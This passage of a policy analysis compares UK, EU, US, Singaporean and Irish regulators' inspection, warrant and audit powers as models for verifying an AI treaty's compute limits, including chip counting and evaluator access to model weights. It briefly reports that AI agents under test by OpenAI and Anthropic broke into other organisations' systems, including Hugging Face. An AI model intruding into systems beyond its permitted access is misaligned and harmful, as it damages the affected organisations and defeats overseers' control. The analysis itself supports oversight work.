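Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. In 2025 it received 16,160 new cases and made 13 site visits. According to a summary of its annual report on Mondaq, it visited premises including restaurants, doctors' surgeries and solicitors' offices because the organisations had ignored people's requests about their data or had not engaged with the complaints process.

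The Commission dealt with the technology companies mainly in other ways. Mondaq counts 498 supervisory contacts with multinational technology firms and 87 formal inquiries still open at the end of the year. One of the inquiries concerned the social media company X and its use of public posts to train AI. The Commission also fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of users' data to China. Letters and fines evidently work against a company that wants to keep doing business in Europe. But those cases were largely about how a company used data, which its contracts and technical documents can help to show. A treaty inspector can't confirm by letter that 10,000 chips are still in a building.

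The CNIL reported between 300 and 350 inspections a year from 2022 to 2024, though the totals include online checks and document reviews as well as visits to premises. UK warrants are probably rare by comparison. Leonard described a warrant as a last resort, and the ICO says in its draft guidance that it typically asks for cooperation before issuing even an assessment notice, unless the matter is urgent or it suspects a serious failing.

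These regulators have little recent practice in entering large computing facilities against the owner's wishes. The ICO spent seven hours at Cambridge Analytica's premises, an office with some servers, and took equipment away. Searching a data centre with tens of thousands of chips would need far more people with different skills, regardless of what the warrant allowed.

### A regulator's entry and a criminal search

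In February 2026 the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit led a search of X's offices in Paris, with support from the EU police agency Europol. The search was part of a criminal investigation whose subjects included X's chatbot Grok. It was not a CNIL inspection under Article 19, so it is not evidence that data protection regulators already raid AI companies.

A criminal search collects evidence for a possible prosecution, and suspects generally have a right to remain silent. A regulator can enter to find out whether a firm is complying, and can often require staff to explain the material they show it. Treaty inspectors need the kind of access a regulator has, because they would find nothing wrong on most visits and would depend on engineers' explanations to reach that conclusion.

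Schedule 15 does not completely separate suspected breaches of regulatory duties from suspected crimes, because the same warrant can cover both, as it did in the Cambridge Analytica case. This overlap is partly why the law limits the use of people's explanations in court. A legislature that borrowed the Schedule for AI would need similar limits, because without them companies' lawyers would advise engineers not to answer inspectors' questions.

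### Whether suspicion can support routine inspections

A judge applying the main ground in Schedule 15 could not approve a routine inspection, because that ground requires suspicion of wrongdoing. A treaty inspectorate that chose a data centre by random draw would know of nothing the operator had done wrong. Parliament could declare every large cluster of chips suspicious in itself, but a judge would then have nothing left to assess.

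The second ground looks more promising because it rests on the firm's refusal to cooperate. The regulator could send an assessment notice to any site drawn at random and apply for a warrant if the operator disobeyed. But this could take weeks, because the ICO says it must generally allow at least 28 days for compliance with a notice, or at least seven in an urgent case without suspicion. If it sent the separate seven-day demand for access only after the firm disobeyed, a judge could not hear the application until at least 35 days after the notice, or 14 in an urgent case, unless the judge excused the regulator from the demand. By comparison, routine chemical inspections require at most five days' notice.

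Entry on suspicion suits challenge inspections much better, because they begin with an allegation. The ICO's application succeeded on the sworn account of Wylie, a former insider, and the whistleblower programmes that Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose for AI might produce similar evidence. An allegation based on secret intelligence would be harder to use, because the accusing government would be very reluctant to let the company's barristers read the intelligence, as barristers in the ICO's case read Wylie's statement.

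Legislators would do better to model routine visits to declared data centres on the Australian monitoring warrant, which a judge can grant on the ground that the check is necessary, or on the French rule that refers the matter to a judge when the occupier objects.

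## Entry without suspicion under telecoms, licensing and network security law

Telecoms and network security regulators often need no suspicion to enter a building. Officials may visit because the occupier runs a transmitter, website or power station of a kind regulated by law. They have to show only that the occupier belongs to the regulated class, and a licence or official register is usually enough to show this. Such a power would suit a treaty inspectorate that picks sites at random, provided the national legislature had first put data centres in a regulated class.

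### Radio inspection in the United States

American law has treated radio this way since the 1930s. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses most users of the radio spectrum, and section 303(n) of the Communications Act lets it inspect the equipment of any station that needs a licence, as well as some stations that its rules exempt from licensing. Its agents may check whether the equipment complies with the law and the conditions of the licence. The section does not require suspicion, advance notice or a warrant. Because it covers stations that ought to have a licence, a pirate broadcaster cannot avoid inspection by not applying for one. An AI statute drafted the same way would cover a company that had failed to declare its chips.

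Section 303(n) also lets the FCC check that stations comply with treaties binding on the United States. A similar clause in an AI law would let domestic inspectors check whether a company complies with the treaty itself, so the legislature would not have to amend the statute each time the treaty's limits changed. However, the section empowers the FCC's own agents and gives international inspectors no right of entry.

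This power is tested hardest in private homes, where many amateur and citizens' band radio operators transmit. The FCC tells them in its public guidance that an agent at the door does not need a search warrant. The FCC reasons that warrants are for criminal matters, and that permission to transmit comes with a duty to allow inspection. In a 2007 case, an FCC agent traced a signal to a house in Corpus Christi, Texas, and asked to see the radio. The owner switched it off but refused to let the agent in. The FCC fined him $7,000 for the refusal, then cut the fine to $225 because he had little income.

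The agent in Corpus Christi never saw the radio. Section 303(n) gives agents no express power to force entry, so the FCC usually punishes a refusal with a fine or the loss of a licence. That may be enough for radio, where the main aim is to stop interference and switching off the transmitter achieves it. But a treaty inspectorate needs to find out what was running, and it could not learn that by imposing a fine.

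The FCC's position on homes is also open to constitutional challenge. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and courts apply it most strictly to the home. American courts accept some warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries, but a hobbyist's spare bedroom is very different from a typical regulated business. The courts do not seem to have ruled directly on whether section 303(n) allows entry to a home against the owner's wishes. Most AI inspections would avoid this problem because large data centres are commercial buildings. It could still arise under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because the treaty's threshold is 16 H100 chips, which fit into two servers that somebody could run in a garage.

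In practice, FCC agents often visit because of a complaint or because their direction-finding equipment has led them to a building. The statute does not require suspicion, but an agency with few field staff tends to go where it expects to find a violation. AI inspectors could learn less from outside a building, because the heat and high electricity use of a chip cluster are also found in many factories.

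### Foreign ships' radios

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, maintains the Radio Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every state. Article 49 covers the inspection of radio stations on ships visiting foreign ports.

When a ship calls at a foreign port, that country's officials may ask to see its radio station licence without suspecting anything is wrong, and the person responsible for the station must help them. They may also ask for the operators' certificates, but may not test the operators' professional knowledge. They may inspect the equipment itself only if the ship cannot produce the licence or they have observed obvious irregularities. If they inspect it, their government must inform the ship's home government without delay. The inspector must also report the result to the master before leaving the ship.

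A similar two-step rule might make AI inspections more acceptable to companies. Inspectors could check a data centre's registration and its records of declared training runs on any visit, and open the racks only if something was missing or plainly wrong. But a competent cheat would keep its paperwork in order. That risk is more serious for an AI treaty than for the Radio Regulations, because a false licence for a ship's radio does little damage.

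Under Article 49, officials of the port state inspect ships that have come into port voluntarily, so foreign inspectors do not need to be let into a building. A data centre cannot travel to its inspectors in this way. Ships carrying chips do pass through foreign ports, but Article 49 does not cover their cargo.

### Ofcom's visits under the Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, gained a newer set of powers under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act covers services on which users share content with one another, search engines and pornography sites. Schedule 12 to the Act, *OFCOM's powers of entry, inspection and audit*, allows entry with or without a warrant and contains a separate power of audit.

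Ofcom may enter without a warrant only if it believes that the provider of a regulated service is using the premises in connection with that service, and only if it gives the occupier seven days' notice. The inspectors must come at a reasonable hour and, if asked, identify themselves and outline their purpose. They may inspect documents and equipment, copy documents and watch the service in operation. They may also require anyone on the premises to provide relevant information or explain a document.

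If Ofcom gives at least seven days' notice, it can require the occupier to carry out a test or demonstration during the visit, and inspectors can watch the results on screen as the system produces them. An AI inspector could use a similar power to have an operator show which jobs a cluster was running at that moment. But a dishonest operator could use the week to arrange an innocent-looking demonstration, so the inspector would also need logs from the days before the notice arrived.

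Without a warrant, inspectors may not search the building, seize anything or use force. Even with a warrant, they may not enter a home or any part of a building used as a dwelling. Parliament therefore avoided the dispute that the FCC has with householders, but neither power covers a small provider that runs its service from a private house.

### When Ofcom needs a warrant

A justice of the peace can issue a warrant under Schedule 12, whereas only a professional judge can issue a data protection warrant. Most justices of the peace in England and Wales are trained volunteers without a law degree. Ofcom must provide sworn written evidence that the provider is using the premises for a regulated service. It must also show reasonable grounds to suspect that the provider is breaking or has broken an enforceable requirement, and that relevant documents, information or equipment are on the premises.

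Ofcom must then meet one of six further conditions. Four apply where somebody has already refused entry after proper notice, ignored an inspector's demand, failed to carry out a required test or disobeyed an audit notice. The other two apply where giving notice would defeat the purpose of the entry or where Ofcom needs access urgently.

These rules leave a gap that matters for routine inspections. If a firm that Ofcom does not suspect of anything turns its inspectors away, the refusal meets one of the six conditions, but Ofcom still has to show grounds to suspect a breach. The refusal does not provide those grounds, because the Schedule excludes inspectors' demands from the list of enforceable requirements. Ofcom could prosecute the people who obstructed it but would still have no lawful way to force entry. Under the Data Protection Act, by contrast, disobeying an assessment notice is itself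 a ground for a warrant. A legislature that used Schedule 12 as a model for random visits to data centres would need to add a similar ground.

With a warrant, officials may search the premises, open containers, operate equipment, take photographs or video and seize documents and equipment. They may use reasonable force if necessary. The warrant lasts one month from the date of issue, compared with seven days for a data protection warrant. It allows only one entry unless it specifies several. Repeat visits within a month would let an AI inspector check whether the same chips were still in place.

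Ofcom authorises people in writing, and the Schedule does not require them to be Ofcom staff. An authorised person executing a warrant may bring anyone who appears necessary, and those helpers may use the same powers under supervision. Ofcom could therefore take a chip engineer into a server hall, which would be useful because few regulators employ one.

Schedule 12 makes it an offence to intentionally obstruct an inspector, ignore an inspector's demand without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly or recklessly give an inspector materially false information. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Engineers and site managers are more likely to take notice of a possible prison sentence than of a fine on their employer. But the Schedule applies only to premises in the United Kingdom, and many of the services that Ofcom regulates have no premises there.

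That may partly explain why Ofcom does not seem to have announced any entry under Schedule 12. It has mostly enforced the Act through written demands and fines. In October 2025, for example, it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information.

### Data centres under the 2018 Regulations and the new Bill

The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 are closer to what an AI treaty would need, because they concern the physical and technical security of infrastructure. They apply to operators of essential services in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health, and to some digital businesses, including cloud providers. Each sector has its own regulator, and Ofcom regulates parts of the internet's infrastructure, such as large exchange points where networks connect.

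Under regulation 16, an inspector may enter an operator's premises at any reasonable time if there are reasonable grounds to believe that entry may be necessary or helpful for the inspection. The inspector does not have to suspect a breach, give a fixed period of notice or get a warrant. Homes are exempt. Inspectors may examine, copy or remove documents and equipment, take statements and carry out tests. They may also order people to leave material undisturbed, which would help to preserve evidence at a data centre. The regulator can also appoint an outside inspector and charge the operator reasonable costs.

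Regulation 16 contains no power to break in. An operator that refuses entry risks an enforcement notice and a fine, and the regulator can ask a civil court for an injunction if the operator disobeys the notice. That could take much longer than the 24 hours in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

The 2018 Regulations do not cover data centres as a category, although the government designated them as critical national infrastructure in 2024. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would add them as a new kind of essential service. The government's policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, says that Ofcom would be the operational regulator, with powers to request information, carry out inspections, interview staff and enter premises to examine infrastructure.

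The Bill would cover data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt (MW), or 10 MW for enterprise data centres, which serve only their owner's needs. Rated IT load is the power supplied to the computing equipment in normal operation. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, which allows a rough comparison with the draft treaty.

| Threshold | Approximate IT load | Approximate number of H100 chips |
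|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: cluster must be in a declared facility | 0.02 MW | 16 |
| UK Bill: data centre serving customers | 1 MW | 800 |
| UK Bill: data centre for the owner's own use | 10 MW | 8,000 |
| Draft treaty: immediate monitoring priority | 12.5 MW | 10,000 |

Ofcom's new powers would therefore cover the clusters that Scher and colleagues want to monitor first, but an AI company could own several thousand chips in its own building and remain outside the Bill. The government could close some of this gap later, because the policy paper describes the scope as adjustable.

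Besides size, the Bill's definition of a data centre service is a problem. It covers providing the building in which IT equipment operates, with its power supply, cooling and security. In many commercial data centres, the operator rents space to tenants who bring their own servers. Ofcom would regulate the operator, while the AI developer could be a tenant with its servers in a locked cage. A right to enter the operator's premises would get an inspector as far as the cage, but it is much less clear whether the inspector could then examine the tenant's chips, particularly if the operator has no key or password.

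Some large cloud companies run data centres solely to deliver their own cloud services. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, these sites could fall under two sets of duties, as data centres and as cloud services. Microsoft has asked for the Bill to exclude them from the data centre rules. If Parliament agreed, the Information Commission rather than Ofcom might supervise many of the buildings that a treaty inspectorate would most want to visit, because the Commission supervises cloud services under the 2018 Regulations.

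The Bill also exempts services provided by the intelligence agencies, and services that handle government data classified as secret or top secret. It covers other data centres operated by or for the Crown. An AI treaty between rival governments would have to deal with military and intelligence sites, and the Bill offers no model for that.

Operators in scope would have three months to register with Ofcom. According to *Data centres*, they would have to supply an address, contact details and the names of representatives, and report significant changes. Ministers could require further categories of information through secondary legislation. Registration would be a modest version of the declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors would have a list of buildings, but operators would have no obvious obligation to count the chips inside them. The list might be manageable, since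 ten operators hold two-thirds of the UK's live capacity, according to the policy paper.

Penalties would be much higher than for an FCC refusal. The maximum for the more serious breaches would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq. For a large cloud company, 4% of turnover could be billions of pounds.

### How far the Bill has got

The Bill entered the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It was carried over into a new session, and the UK Parliament website records its reintroduction at report stage on 14 May 2026. The House of Lords was still amending it in October.

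The two Houses have not yet agreed on the Bill's text. On 24 November 2026, MPs considered the Lords' amendments and voted by 260 to 98 to reject one of them, Amendment 108, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Even after the Bill becomes law, its data centre provisions will need secondary legislation to take effect. Ofcom therefore has not entered any data centres under these powers, and will not for some time.

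AI became a larger part of the debate after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reported that on 12 October the government announced it would explore strengthening the Bill against AI risks. A week later the government tabled an amendment intended to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that the details would come in later regulations, and that the government also proposed to limit which foreign partners could receive information.

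Commentators disagree about how much power the amendment would give the government. Smith (2026), in the UnHerd opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, says it would let the government gather information only after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, which he thinks is too narrow. Miller works at a company that monitors such agents, so he has a commercial interest in wider rules. But he also reports that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

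Both writers could be partly right, since a clause can give officials wide powers once a narrow condition is met. If that condition is an incident, the clause might help with investigations afterwards, but it could not support routine visits to a laboratory where none has occurred.

Some peers wanted to go further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes amendments from Lord Tarassenko concerning statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The government rejected Lord Birt's proposal for a single Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the current division between sector regulators. It also resisted Lord Clement-Jones's proposal for a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or was used as a weapon.

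The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported his remarks at the start of December, when the Bill was still before Parliament. The Bill's data centre provisions would send in Ofcom's inspectors to check security, which is a different task from checking how developers manage risks.

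### Inspections under the EU's NIS2 Directive

The European Union's equivalent is the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which member states must write into their own law. Article 32 covers "essential entities", which include large data centre providers. National cybersecurity authorities must be able to inspect these entities on site and supervise them remotely, including through random checks by trained professionals. The authorities must also be able to order security audits and request access to data and documents.

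Article 32 mentions random checks, which makes it a good match for a treaty inspectorate's random draw. Medium-sized data centre providers usually fall into a lower category, "important entities", under Article 33. Authorities supervise these companies only after receiving evidence or another indication of a breach, so inspecting a smaller company requires something close to suspicion.

NIS2 has a more serious gap for AI. Under its recitals, the term "data centre service" does not cover a company's own in-house data centre. An AI developer that builds a huge facility purely for its own training runs might therefore fall outside the data centre rules, although it could still be an essential entity for another reason, such as selling cloud services. The British Bill would cover the same facility once it reached 10 MW.

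The Directive also leaves the procedure to each member state, including what happens when a company refuses entry. Member states had until October 2024 to adopt their laws, but France's National Assembly passed its bill only on 17 November 2026, by 464 votes to 64, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). A joint committee of deputies and senators still has to agree on the text. After that, the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, will build up its checks over two years. The government expects the law to cover more than 18,000 companies across 18 sectors, so even a well-staffed agency could visit only a small fraction of them each year.

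Singapore has chosen to license large data centres, much like radio stations. Its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules with the passing of new Bill* reported that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres would need a licence. The law covers data centres with at least 10 MW of electrical capacity or average annual revenue of at least S$100 million from users in Singapore. The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. Licensing gives a government another way to get inspectors in, because it can make access a condition of operating.

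### What a security inspector looks for

The British, European and Singaporean rules for data centres aim to keep services running and attackers out. *Data centres* describes how two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed in a heatwave in July 2022, taking down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. An inspector looking into the risk of such a failure would examine the cooling, backup power and recovery plans. Other inspectors would check who can enter the server hall, how the operator detects intruders and whether it reports incidents on time.

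Some of this would be useful to a treaty inspectorate. Records of electricity use and cooling indicate how much computing a site could be doing. Entry logs could show when somebody moved equipment. Good security also makes it harder for thieves to copy a powerful model.

None of these checks would show what a model is being trained to do. A company could carry out a training run that a treaty forbids in a well-guarded, well-cooled hall and still pass a security inspection. Electricity readings would not be enough either, because a cluster can draw similar amounts of power whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions with an old one. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to examine the jobs running on the machines, and security law gives them little reason to do so.

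Ofcom's inspection powers under the Online Safety Act are closer to what AI inspection would need, because inspectors can watch a service's systems in operation. But Schedule 12 lets them use these powers only as far as Ofcom's functions under that Act require. Those functions concern the safety of people who use online services, and an AI model still in training has no users.

Ministers could not easily solve this by using regulations under the new Bill to cap the computing power a company may use to train a model. The Bill's long title, which sets out its purpose, refers to the "security and resilience of network and information systems" used for essential activities, and a training cap would be hard to fit under that description. Parliament would probably have to pass another Act before an inspector could check whether a company was complying with a cap.

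## Audits and compelled access to systems

An audit power lets a regulator make a firm show that it is complying with the law. The regulator serves a written notice, and the firm must then let the auditors in, show its systems on a screen and explain them. Unlike officials with a search warrant, auditors can't force entry, but a firm that refuses to let them in risks a penalty.

An audit works badly against a company that would rather pay a penalty than comply, but if the company cooperates, an audit can reveal more than a search. Officials searching a data centre would not know which of its thousands of servers had trained a particular model, or where the logs were. An audit notice can oblige the operator, whose engineers do know, to take officials to the right place.

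### Assessment notices under UK data protection law

Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the UK's data protection regulator can serve an assessment notice on almost any organisation that handles personal data, without suspecting it of wrongdoing. The notice can require the organisation to let officials into named premises, direct them to documents and equipment, help them view information on its computers, supply copies and explain what they see. Officials may also watch the organisation processing personal data and interview staff who are willing.

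The deadline depends on what the regulator can truthfully state in the notice.

| What the regulator states | Earliest deadline | Does an appeal suspend the duty to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither urgency nor suspicion | 28 days, the time allowed for an appeal | Yes |
| The firm needs to comply urgently | 7 days | No |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach or offence, and a need for compliance within 7 days | No minimum | No |

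Officials with grounds for suspicion could hand over the notice at reception and start work the same day, as long as the premises are not a home. If they have no such grounds, they must give the firm at least a week, which would be too long for a treaty's random inspections. To avoid the wait by treating every data centre as urgent, the regulator would have to give reasons each time, and the firm could ask a court to set aside the claim of urgency.

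A legislature could fix this fairly easily by writing shorter deadlines into an AI statute. It would also have to change the purpose of the notice, which is currently to assess compliance with data protection law. The penalties could stay as they are. A firm that disobeys an assessment notice faces a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Ofcom's audit notices

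Ofcom's equivalent is the audit notice, in Schedule 12 to the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Ofcom can use one to check whether a provider is complying with its duties, or to assess how likely the provider is to break them and what would reduce that risk. An AI regulator with the second power could examine a laboratory's plans for its next model before the laboratory had exceeded any limit.

An audit notice can require much the same help as an assessment notice, and more help with software. The provider may have to show auditors a named algorithm working in real time, or run a specified test while they watch. Ofcom can charge the provider some or all of the reasonable costs. It may not demand entry to a home or access to legally privileged material and, as with an assessment notice, it can interview only staff who are willing.

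The provider always gets at least 28 days' notice, because the Schedule has no urgent version of the audit. Ofcom may later vary the notice only to make it less onerous. If auditors counting servers found a room that the notice did not mention, they would need the provider's agreement, another 28-day notice or a different power before they could inspect it.

Serving a preservation order with the audit notice would make it riskier for a firm to delete records during those 28 days. Ofcom already has a narrow power of this kind. It can order a service not to alter or delete information about a child who has died, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted updated Online Safety Information Powers Guidance*. An AI statute could create a similar power covering training logs and access records.

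### Watching a test from another country

An audit covers only what auditors can view on premises in the United Kingdom. For providers based elsewhere, Ofcom can issue a remote viewing notice, which obliges the provider to show its systems to an official over the internet. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) anticipates that this will happen on an ordinary screen-sharing call. The official can watch an algorithm in normal operation or watch a test, and the provider gets at least seven days' notice.

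Before a test, Ofcom expects to send the provider a draft of the notice and discuss the technical details. It may supply the test data itself and password-protect the files to make the results credible. The provider's employees run the test, usually on a server separate from the live service. Ofcom's officials cannot operate anything themselves. Ofcom does not expect to demand continuous tests, and expects to reserve remote viewing for more serious or complex cases.

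Disobeying the notice is a criminal offence. Ofcom can also make the provider name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure compliance. If the provider disobeys, that manager also commits an offence if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. This puts pressure on a particular person, though less if that person lives abroad and never visits Britain.

Remote viewing would be attractive for an AI treaty because inspectors would not have to enter the premises. It could cover a computer in a country that refuses to admit them, if the company had enough business elsewhere to fear the penalty. However, a shared screen is weak evidence of what is on the machine behind it. An employee could open an old model and present it as the new one, or show the job list for only half of a cluster. Ofcom can guard against this to some extent by opening an account on the service and checking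 that it behaves as it did in the test, but outsiders cannot do this with a model that the company has not released.

### Reports by outside experts

Ofcom can also bring in a "skilled person", an outside expert, to report on matters it considers relevant. Ofcom either appoints the expert itself or requires the provider to appoint someone Ofcom has nominated and approved. The provider must give the expert any help they reasonably need. Ofcom may use this power to investigate a possible breach or to understand the risk of one. Its guidance gives the example of a technically complex subject that Ofcom lacks the in-house skills to assess. The data protection regulator's power to demand a technical report, which dates from 2025, serves a similar purpose.

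This may be the most useful provision in the British statutes for AI inspection, since regulators are short of such expertise. But independent experts are hard to find. Ofcom will generally accept only someone who is independent of the provider or can show that no conflict of interest could arise. The engineers who know most about training clusters tend to work for chip makers, cloud companies and AI laboratories, and many of the others hope to work for them.

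### Document requests and model evaluations under the EU AI Act

The European Union has created audit powers specifically for AI models. They apply to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other firms build into their products.

The first step is a request for documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask a provider for its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. According to the summary on the Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider beforehand. The documentation must include the computing power used in training and how long training took. A treaty inspectorate would want both figures, but here the provider supplies them itself.

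The next step is to evaluate the model. Article 92, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page, lets the Commission do this if it finds that the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. Systemic risks are serious risks from the most capable models that could spread widely. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission does not need to suspect a breach in either case. It can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access through an application programming interface (API), which other software uses to send questions to a model, or through other technical means, including source code.

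An inspector with only API access could see how a model responds but would learn very little about how the company made it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, allows the European Commission much deeper access. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour. It can also ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which prevents the company from learning which weaknesses they are probing and preparing the model for the next round.

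Under the same regulation, when the Commission chooses an expert, it must assess their independence by considering shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain adequate information security. Providers can object to the choice of an expert, with reasons, but cannot veto it.

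The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and can also restrict the model's availability in the EU. Article 92 does not let it send anyone into a building. Article 75a allows inspections of premises, but these concern AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, which are legally distinct from the models inside them.

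Timing may be a bigger problem for a treaty. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to its guidance on enforcement. But a company could still argue that an unreleased model falls outside Article 92, and it would have a stronger case if it never meant to sell the model in Europe. The training runs that most worry the drafters of AI treaties could be of this kind.

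### Source code under Article 74(13)

National market surveillance authorities have a separate right to source code for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing. Under Article 74(13), an authority must make a reasoned request and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must first have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

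Requiring inspectors to try every less intrusive method before asking for the code makes sense as protection for trade secrets, but an inspector with only a day or two on site would not have time.

Source code also reveals less about modern AI than about ordinary software. The program that runs a large language model can be fairly short, and two models with the same program can behave very differently because their weights differ. The training program is more useful to an inspector because its settings can show how many chips a run was designed to use and how much data it was meant to process. A statute for treaty inspections should therefore name weights, training code and logs. If it refers only to "source code", the authority might spend months in court over whether that term covers all three.

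### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission's power to enforce these rules against model providers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is probably right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, described the requests as sent that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, published that weekend.

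Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies. One set of requests covered safety and security, independent external evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The other asked companies that had not published the required summary of their training data how they complied with copyright law. Virkkunen later put the numbers at about 10 for safety and about 20 for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

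It is unclear how binding these letters were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, a firm may ignore a "simple" request, and risks a fine only if it replies with incorrect or misleading information. For general-purpose models, Mondaq treats requests under Article 91 as binding, with fines for ignoring them. Few large companies are likely to ignore such a letter, since doing so would make a formal evaluation more likely.

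The requests followed a summer in which models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The Commission had been in close contact with both companies, but its first formal response was to ask questions. It does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation since then. TVN24 quotes Virkkunen as saying that the models are now so advanced that assessing them is increasingly hard and takes expertise and enough time. The Commission sent companies guidance on how outside evaluators should do the work. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office has also asked for expert input on "embedded evaluations", a term that usually means evaluators working inside the developer.

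Of the regulators described here, the Commission has the strongest legal power to examine an AI model, but it has not used that power as far as the public record shows. Nobody yet knows how a provider would react to a demand for its weights, or whether the Commission could protect them from theft. A treaty inspectorate would face both problems with less goodwill.

### Voluntary supervision in Ireland

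The AI Office regards technical discussions with providers as "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has used a similar approach for several years. A unit of the Irish regulator talks to large technology companies about products they plan to launch. Companies usually take part voluntarily. They give the unit some access to the product, answer its questions and receive recommendations, and the unit keeps monitoring after the launch.

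The Data Protection Commission dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to its figures in Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026). These came from companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and X, and 79% of the engagements involved generative AI. In 2024 and 2025, 59% of AI launches received recommendations. The median number was three, and 72% of the recommendations concerned transparency. Engagement with the regulator caused no delay for 95% of launches.

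The total of 180 is high compared with the 13 site visits the same regulator made in 2025 across all its work. It shows that companies will talk to a regulator about unreleased products when doing so makes later trouble less likely. But the total counts conversations, which could range from a long technical review to a short exchange of letters. The 95% figure is just as ambiguous, since most products may have needed only small changes, or the regulator may seldom have asked for anything that would delay a launch. None of the figures measures how often companies followed the advice, and the regulator does not certify any product as lawful.

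In 2024 Meta paused its plan to train a model on users' posts after the regulator asked it to. It returned in February 2025 with a revised plan that had more filtering and clearer notices, and the regulator found no grounds for further action. Another company wanted to train on every public post since its platform began, but agreed to leave out posts from before 2014.

In January 2025 the regulator's staff were monitoring a live chatbot when they found that people using it on their phones without a subscription could not opt out of AI training. The fault may have affected 7.7 million users in Europe, and the company fixed it by February. Staff needed no special access because the product was already public, but the same method would not help them inspect a model inside a laboratory.

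Cooperation also depended on the regulator's power to go to court. When Twitter, now X, refused in August 2024 to stop using personal data to train its Grok model, the regulator went to the High Court, and the company then undertook to stop and to delete the data. Most of the supervision consisted of reviewing documents. ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* describes officials assessing thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments and compliance documents. Documents of that kind could not establish how many chips a company has.

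### Counting chips

An assessment notice comes closest to what inspectors would need for a chip count, because it can require a firm to direct officials to equipment of a particular description and let them examine it. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a tenth of the declared racks were empty, a random sample of 30 would include at least one empty rack about 96% of the time. The inspectors have to choose the sample themselves, on the day, so the notice should cover the whole site without specifying which racks they will check.

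Remote viewing is much weaker for counting hardware, since an operator could show the same rack twice. A document request produces only the operator's own count. An audit notice has to name the premises, so it would not help with a cluster that the inspectors did not know about.

### Measuring training runs

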